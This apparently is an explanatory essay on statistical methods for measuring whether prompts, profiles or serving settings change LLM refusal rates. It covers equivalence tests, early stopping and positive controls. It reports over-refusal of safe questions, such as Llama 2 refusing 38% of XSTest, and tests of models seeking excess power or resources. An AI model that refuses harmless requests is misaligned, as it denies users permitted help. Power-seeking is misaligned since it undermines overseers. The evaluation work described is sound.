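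A prompt can be borderline for one model and not for another. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or build a weapon in Minecraft, with 25 in each of ten categories. Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of them, and a Mistral model refused 0.8%. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions about violent or illegal acts in a harmless setting, so these were not borderline for it, and a profile could hardly have raised its refusal rate on them. GPT-4 refused 16 of the 250, and 13 of those asked for private information about fictional characters. A change in GPT-4's rate could therefore reflect its handling of a single kind of question.

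These models date from 2023, but the same question about what the prompts represent applies to newer models. A set like this contains short, handwritten questions with alarming words, which are not what users normally ask. If 5% of real requests are borderline and a profile raises refusal of those by 7 percentage points but has no effect on the rest, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.35 points. Testing borderline prompts is a good way to find out whether a profile has any effect. To estimate how many extra refusals it causes in practice, the evaluator also needs to know how common such prompts are.

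Selecting prompts can create a false effect if the evaluator uses the same responses for selection and analysis. In the running example, the model answered 352 of the 400 prompts without the profile. Suppose the evaluator keeps only those 352 to test whether the profile makes the model refuse them. The baseline refusal rate is then zero by construction. Under the noise assumed earlier, the model would refuse about ten of them in a second run without the profile. A profile with no effect would therefore seem to raise the refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points, and the exact p-value for a split of 10 to 0 is 0.002.

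As with profiles picked for their high refusal rates, the evaluator should collect new responses in both conditions and exclude those used for selection. Arcuschin and colleagues take a similar precaution with hypotheses, using 30 applications per dataset to generate possible biases and hundreds or thousands to test them. The selection also shouldn't favour prompts with a difference in one direction. If the evaluator keeps prompts that the model refused more often with the profile in the pilot, the new estimate will be correct for those prompts but too high for borderline prompts in general. Selecting prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered when no profile was given avoids this.

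### Why weak studies exaggerate

With 400 prompts and 7% discordant pairs, an observed gap has to be at least 2.6 points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant result is therefore an overestimate. Gelman and Carlin call the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect the exaggeration ratio. In the running example it depends on the true gap like this:

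| True gap (points) | Power | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 12% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The significant estimates are similar in all three rows, so a reader who sees only a significant gap of 3 points can't tell which row applies. With a true gap of 1 point, about 3% of the significant results would also have the wrong sign. At 80% power, Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 and practically no risk of a wrong sign, and they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%.

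The true gap used in this calculation has to come from outside the study. Some researchers instead use the difference they observed. *Capable but Careless* (2026) does this for its main comparisons of how often computer-using agents leak private information, and reports power above 99.7% for each. Power calculated this way adds no information beyond the p-value, because a large observed difference always gives high power and a result exactly at the 5% threshold always gives about 50%. The paper's minimum detectable effects, 11.7 points with 117 cases and 17.2 with 50, are more useful because they don't depend on the results.

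Gelman later wrote, in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarise results by their statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original paper recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. The disagreement is about how to analyse studies and does not affect the arithmetic. Selecting significant results causes the exaggeration, so an evaluator who reports every gap with its interval, significant or not, largely avoids it.

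### Stopping early

Checking the results during data collection and stopping as soon as they are significant raises the false positive rate. If the evaluator looks four times, after each quarter of the prompts, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the rate rises from 5% to about 13%. With ten looks, it is about 19%.

The O'Brien-Fleming method, which comes from clinical trials, allows several looks by making the early thresholds very strict. The cutoff at each look is the final cutoff divided by the square root of the share of the data collected so far. For four looks, a final cutoff of 2.02 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%:

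| Prompts so far | Cutoff (standard errors) | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 4.05 | 0.00005 |
| 310 | 2.86 | 0.004 |
| 465 | 2.34 | 0.019 |
| 620 | 2.02 | 0.043 |

The option to stop early raises the maximum number of prompts only from about 610 to 620. The first look, after 155 prompts, is pointless here because the evaluator would have only about 11 discordant pairs. Even a split of 11 to 0 has an exact p-value of 0.001, which is too high to stop at that look.

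Arcuschin and colleagues use a version of this method. They also drop an attribute if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, it has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Dropping an attribute early can't create a false positive. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the model calls. At the final look they apply the full threshold, as if there had been no earlier looks, so the overall error rate is slightly above the intended level. With four looks at the 5% level it would be about 6%, though the excess is smaller at the much stricter thresholds they used.

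Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, because the study stops when the estimate is high by chance. In the running example, the study stops after 310 prompts only if the estimated gap reaches about 4.3 points, even if the true gap is 3.

Pilditch's tool avoids this by stopping when the interval around a score is narrow enough, whether or not the result is interesting. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned responses each (200 items asked ten times), it would have cut the number of responses by 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. A 2.2-point difference is acceptable for a rough score, but it is most of the gap in the running example. When comparing refusal rates, the evaluator should therefore apply the rule to the interval for the paired gap. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power requires a 95% interval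 about 4.2 points wide.

Two of the tool's precautions are especially relevant to refusals. It requires the items to be in random order, since a study that works through a file sorted by topic could stop before reaching most of the topics. When a score is below 1%, it also treats the interval as five times as wide as it is. Without this adjustment, a run of answers with no refusals could produce a narrow interval and end the study before the first refusal appeared.

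## When does a study show that refusal did not change?

A non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with no change. They may also be compatible with a large one. In the running example, the unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.21, but its interval reached 7.7 points, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have been wrong to report that the profile leaves refusal unchanged.

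Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect.

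No sample can show that a gap is exactly zero, but a study can show that the gap is smaller than some stated size.

### Two one-sided tests

The evaluator first sets a margin, the smallest change in the refusal rate that would matter, such as 3 percentage points. In an equivalence test, the evaluator then tests the hypothesis that the profile changes the refusal rate by at least that much. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, which uses one test against a rise of 3 points or more and another against a fall of 3 points or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the two conditions equivalent within 3 points.

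Suppose a new profile gives 14 discordant pairs in each direction on the 400 prompts. The gap is zero and its standard error is √28/400, or 1.32 points. A margin of 3 points is 2.27 standard errors from zero, so both tests have a p-value of 0.012 and the profile passes. With a margin of 2 points, both p-values are 0.065 and it fails. A tie is the most favourable result, so no profile with 28 discordant pairs out of 400 could pass with a 2-point margin.

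A quicker way to get the same result is to check whether the 90% interval, here ±2.2 points, lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true change can't be both a large rise and a large fall.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a study can have any of four outcomes:

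| Prompts | Discordant pairs | Gap (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 to 8 | 3.0 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 0.8 to 5.2 | yes | no |
| 400 | 14 to 14 | 0.0 | −2.6 to 2.6 | −2.2 to 2.2 | no | yes |
| 4,000 | 160 to 120 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 4 to 3 | 1.0 | −4.2 to 6.2 | −3.3 to 5.3 | no | no |

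The study with 100 prompts is inconclusive, although its p-value alone looks much like that of a study that found no change. The outcome in the third row also occurs in practice. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether six models become less safe when software has them work in several steps instead of answering directly. One such setup, ReAct, lowered a combined safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 90% interval, from −1.19 to −0.30, was within the 2-point margin Gringras had preregistered.

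*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) also covers methods for testing whether there is any effect, such as the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For example, an even split of 28 discordant pairs is 4.3 times as likely if both directions are equally probable as under an alternative hypothesis in which every underlying split is equally plausible beforehand. The ratio drops to 1.6 if the larger share is instead expected to be below about 70% under the alternative. The choice of alternative therefore has to be justified, just as the choice of margin does in an equivalence test.

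### How many prompts does equivalence take?

If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test can fail on either side. For 80% power, each side can therefore have only a 10% chance of failure, and 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 in the sample-size formula. With a share *ψ* of discordant pairs and a margin *m*,

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *ψ*/*m*² = 8.56 × 0.07/0.03²

This gives about 670 pairs, slightly more than the 610 needed to detect a 3-point gap. With 400 pairs, power is only 47%. If the profile really raises refusal by 1 point, which the evaluator would consider harmless, the study needs about 1,080 pairs to show that the change is below 3 points.

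*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides tables of sample sizes for equivalence tests, but uses 0.84 in the formula. In this example, that gives 480 pairs and 60% power instead of 80%. The sample sizes in those tables should be about 39% higher.

If a judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the measured difference shrinks, which makes a test for a difference more cautious but an equivalence test too lenient. For example, if the judge catches 90% of refusals and mistakes 2% of answers for refusals, a true rise of 3.4 points will look like 3.0 on average. Treating related prompts as independent also makes equivalence too easy to declare. With the earlier design effect of 2.2, the 90% interval for the 14-to-14 split widens to ±3.2 points, and the profile no longer passes the equivalence test.

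### Choosing the margin

Evaluators have to fix the margin in advance because any dataset supports equivalence at some margin. An evaluator who first saw the interval of ±2.2 points could choose a margin of 2.5 and claim equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a better name, "exclusion bounds", for margins calculated from the data. These bounds show which effects the study rules out, and readers can decide whether that is enough.

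Singh checked 16 published claims that compressing a model to reduce its running costs had not made it worse. None stated a margin in advance, and the audit shows how much the choice of margin matters. An early version used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, and four claims appeared to rest on too few test items. Singh later withdrew this reading because nobody had set those differences as a standard. With a uniform margin of 2 points, only one of the 11 claims that could be assessed rested on too few items.

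In medicine, researchers can ask patients how large a change matters to them. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better after an improvement of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. For refusals, the evaluator can work out how many people the margin would affect. On a service with a million borderline requests, a margin of 3 points means treating up to 30,000 additional refusals as unimportant.

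When there is no such basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This seems a poor choice for refusal studies, because the margin would then depend on how many prompts the researchers could run. With 100 prompts and 7% discordant pairs, the margin would be 7.7 percentage points.

A change in the refusal rate is often harmful in only one direction, which is a rise for harmless requests and a fall for dangerous ones. A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful direction, so with the same 3-point margin it needs about 480 pairs instead of the 670 needed to test both directions. The evaluator can also use two unequal margins, for example allowing refusals of dangerous requests to rise by 3 points but to fall by only half a point.

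A claim that none of 20 profiles changes refusal requires all 20 to pass an equivalence test. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time, even if no profile has any effect.

### Flips that cancel out

A model can respond differently to individual prompts even when the average change is zero. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 sets of test results. The two scores were identical in 145 of these, but in 128 of those, the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, with 198 items, 17% went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

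The discordant pairs reveal such changes, but some of them are sampling noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the same unmodified model twice on 40 difficult maths and programming problems, and the two runs had different outcomes on nine. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often two runs of the same condition disagree. Subtracting that share, averaged over the two conditions, from the share of discordant pairs gives

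7% − 5% = 2% = average of *d*²

where *d* is again the profile's effect on a prompt's refusal probability. The formula follows from multiplying out the probabilities of disagreement. An average *d*² of 2% could mean that the profile raises the probability of refusal by two-thirds on nine prompts, lowers it by two-thirds on another nine and does nothing to the other 382. The equivalence test would still pass, though users who send those 18 requests would notice a big difference.

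With 400 prompts this estimate is rough, because it depends on the difference between 28 discordant pairs and the 20 expected from noise, and each count has a standard error of about 5. To claim that the profile has little effect on refusal for any individual prompt, an evaluator should collect repeated responses in both conditions and report intervals for both the average of *d*² and the gap.

Averages over models or types of prompt can hide changes too. In one of Gringras's comparisons, the average effect on flattery of the user's opinions was close to zero, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. ReAct was equivalent to direct answers on the combined score from four benchmarks, but on the only benchmark about refusals, it lowered the share of correct decisions by 5.2 points (90% interval 4.1 to 6.4). That benchmark contains 375 harmless prompts and 125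 harmful ones, so its score can stay the same even when a model refuses more of both.

### Rare refusals and rare failures to refuse

A margin of 3 points is too wide for rare outcomes. Suppose a model answers 0.2% of dangerous requests and a profile raises this to 0.4%. The refusal rate falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%, but the number of dangerous answers per million such requests doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. The margin should instead be a ratio, such as a rise of no more than half in the rate of dangerous answers, or a much smaller difference in points.

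Detecting such changes takes very large samples. With 400 prompts, the evaluator would expect about one dangerous answer without the profile and one or two with it. Detecting the doubling with 80% power takes about 11,700 prompts per condition if failures in the two conditions are unrelated, or about 4,000 if every prompt that fails without the profile also fails with it. If the risk hasn't changed, showing that it hasn't doubled takes about 6,200 prompts per condition with unrelated failures. Even with no failures, it takes 1,500 prompts to put a rate below 0.2% using the rule of three.

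The same numbers apply to rare refusals of harmless requests, but the margin can usually be wider because an unnecessary refusal does less damage than a dangerous answer.

### Do batch settings change refusals?

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied whether batch size affects model responses, although it might be expected to have no effect. Servers often process several requests together in a batch, which slightly changes how the hardware rounds its calculations. Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts in batches of different sizes, at temperature 0. Labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability questions, which suggested that batching mainly disturbs safety behaviour.

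Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals counted as changes. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it relies on one reviewer. In an extension to 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (a ratio of 0.94), with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

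Some changes were real, however. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed, and the labels of 22 changed again. None changed with software that makes the calculations independent of batch size.

A further experiment varied which other requests shared the batch. Kadadekar reports no overall effect, with a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points. But 28 of the 31 changes in a clear direction were towards unsafe answers, which is hard to reconcile with a null result on McNemar's test. The 31 changes come from three conditions and may involve some of the same prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 31 independent changes would be. The experiment rules out only a large effect, and Kadadekar rightly does not present it as proof that the other requests are harmless.

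### Could the study have found a change?

If a judge labelled every response as an answer, any two conditions would appear to have the same refusal rate. An evaluator who claims that refusal did not change should therefore also show that the same procedure detects a change when there is one.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October, does this for changes in a model's tendencies after further training. The main test has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more power or resources than it needs, each worded in six ways. Another has 35 harmful requests. Kaplan included two kinds of check:

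- **Null test:** 40 versions of the models answered everything twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for two versions on self-interest and for none on harmful requests, about what chance would produce.
- **Positive control:** Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice, which should make it behave worse. Acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 12 points compared with training on correct advice, with an interval from 8 to 17.

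For refusals, a positive control could be a profile that states a plan to misuse the answers.

When training contained 75% harmful advice, the self-interest result fell by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to 0.9. Kaplan compares this with a margin of 5 points, but did not set that margin before the measurements, so it is an exclusion bound. In the September study of answer quality, Kaplan set the margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The interval in the October study also does not account for differences between servers of up to about 3 points.

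The result is weak evidence about refusals because, with only 35 harmful requests, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect in this comparison was 14.7 percentage points. Kaplan calculates that detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The change was also near zero only when the model reasoned before answering. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same model's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was 30 points lower than that of the version trained on correct advice.
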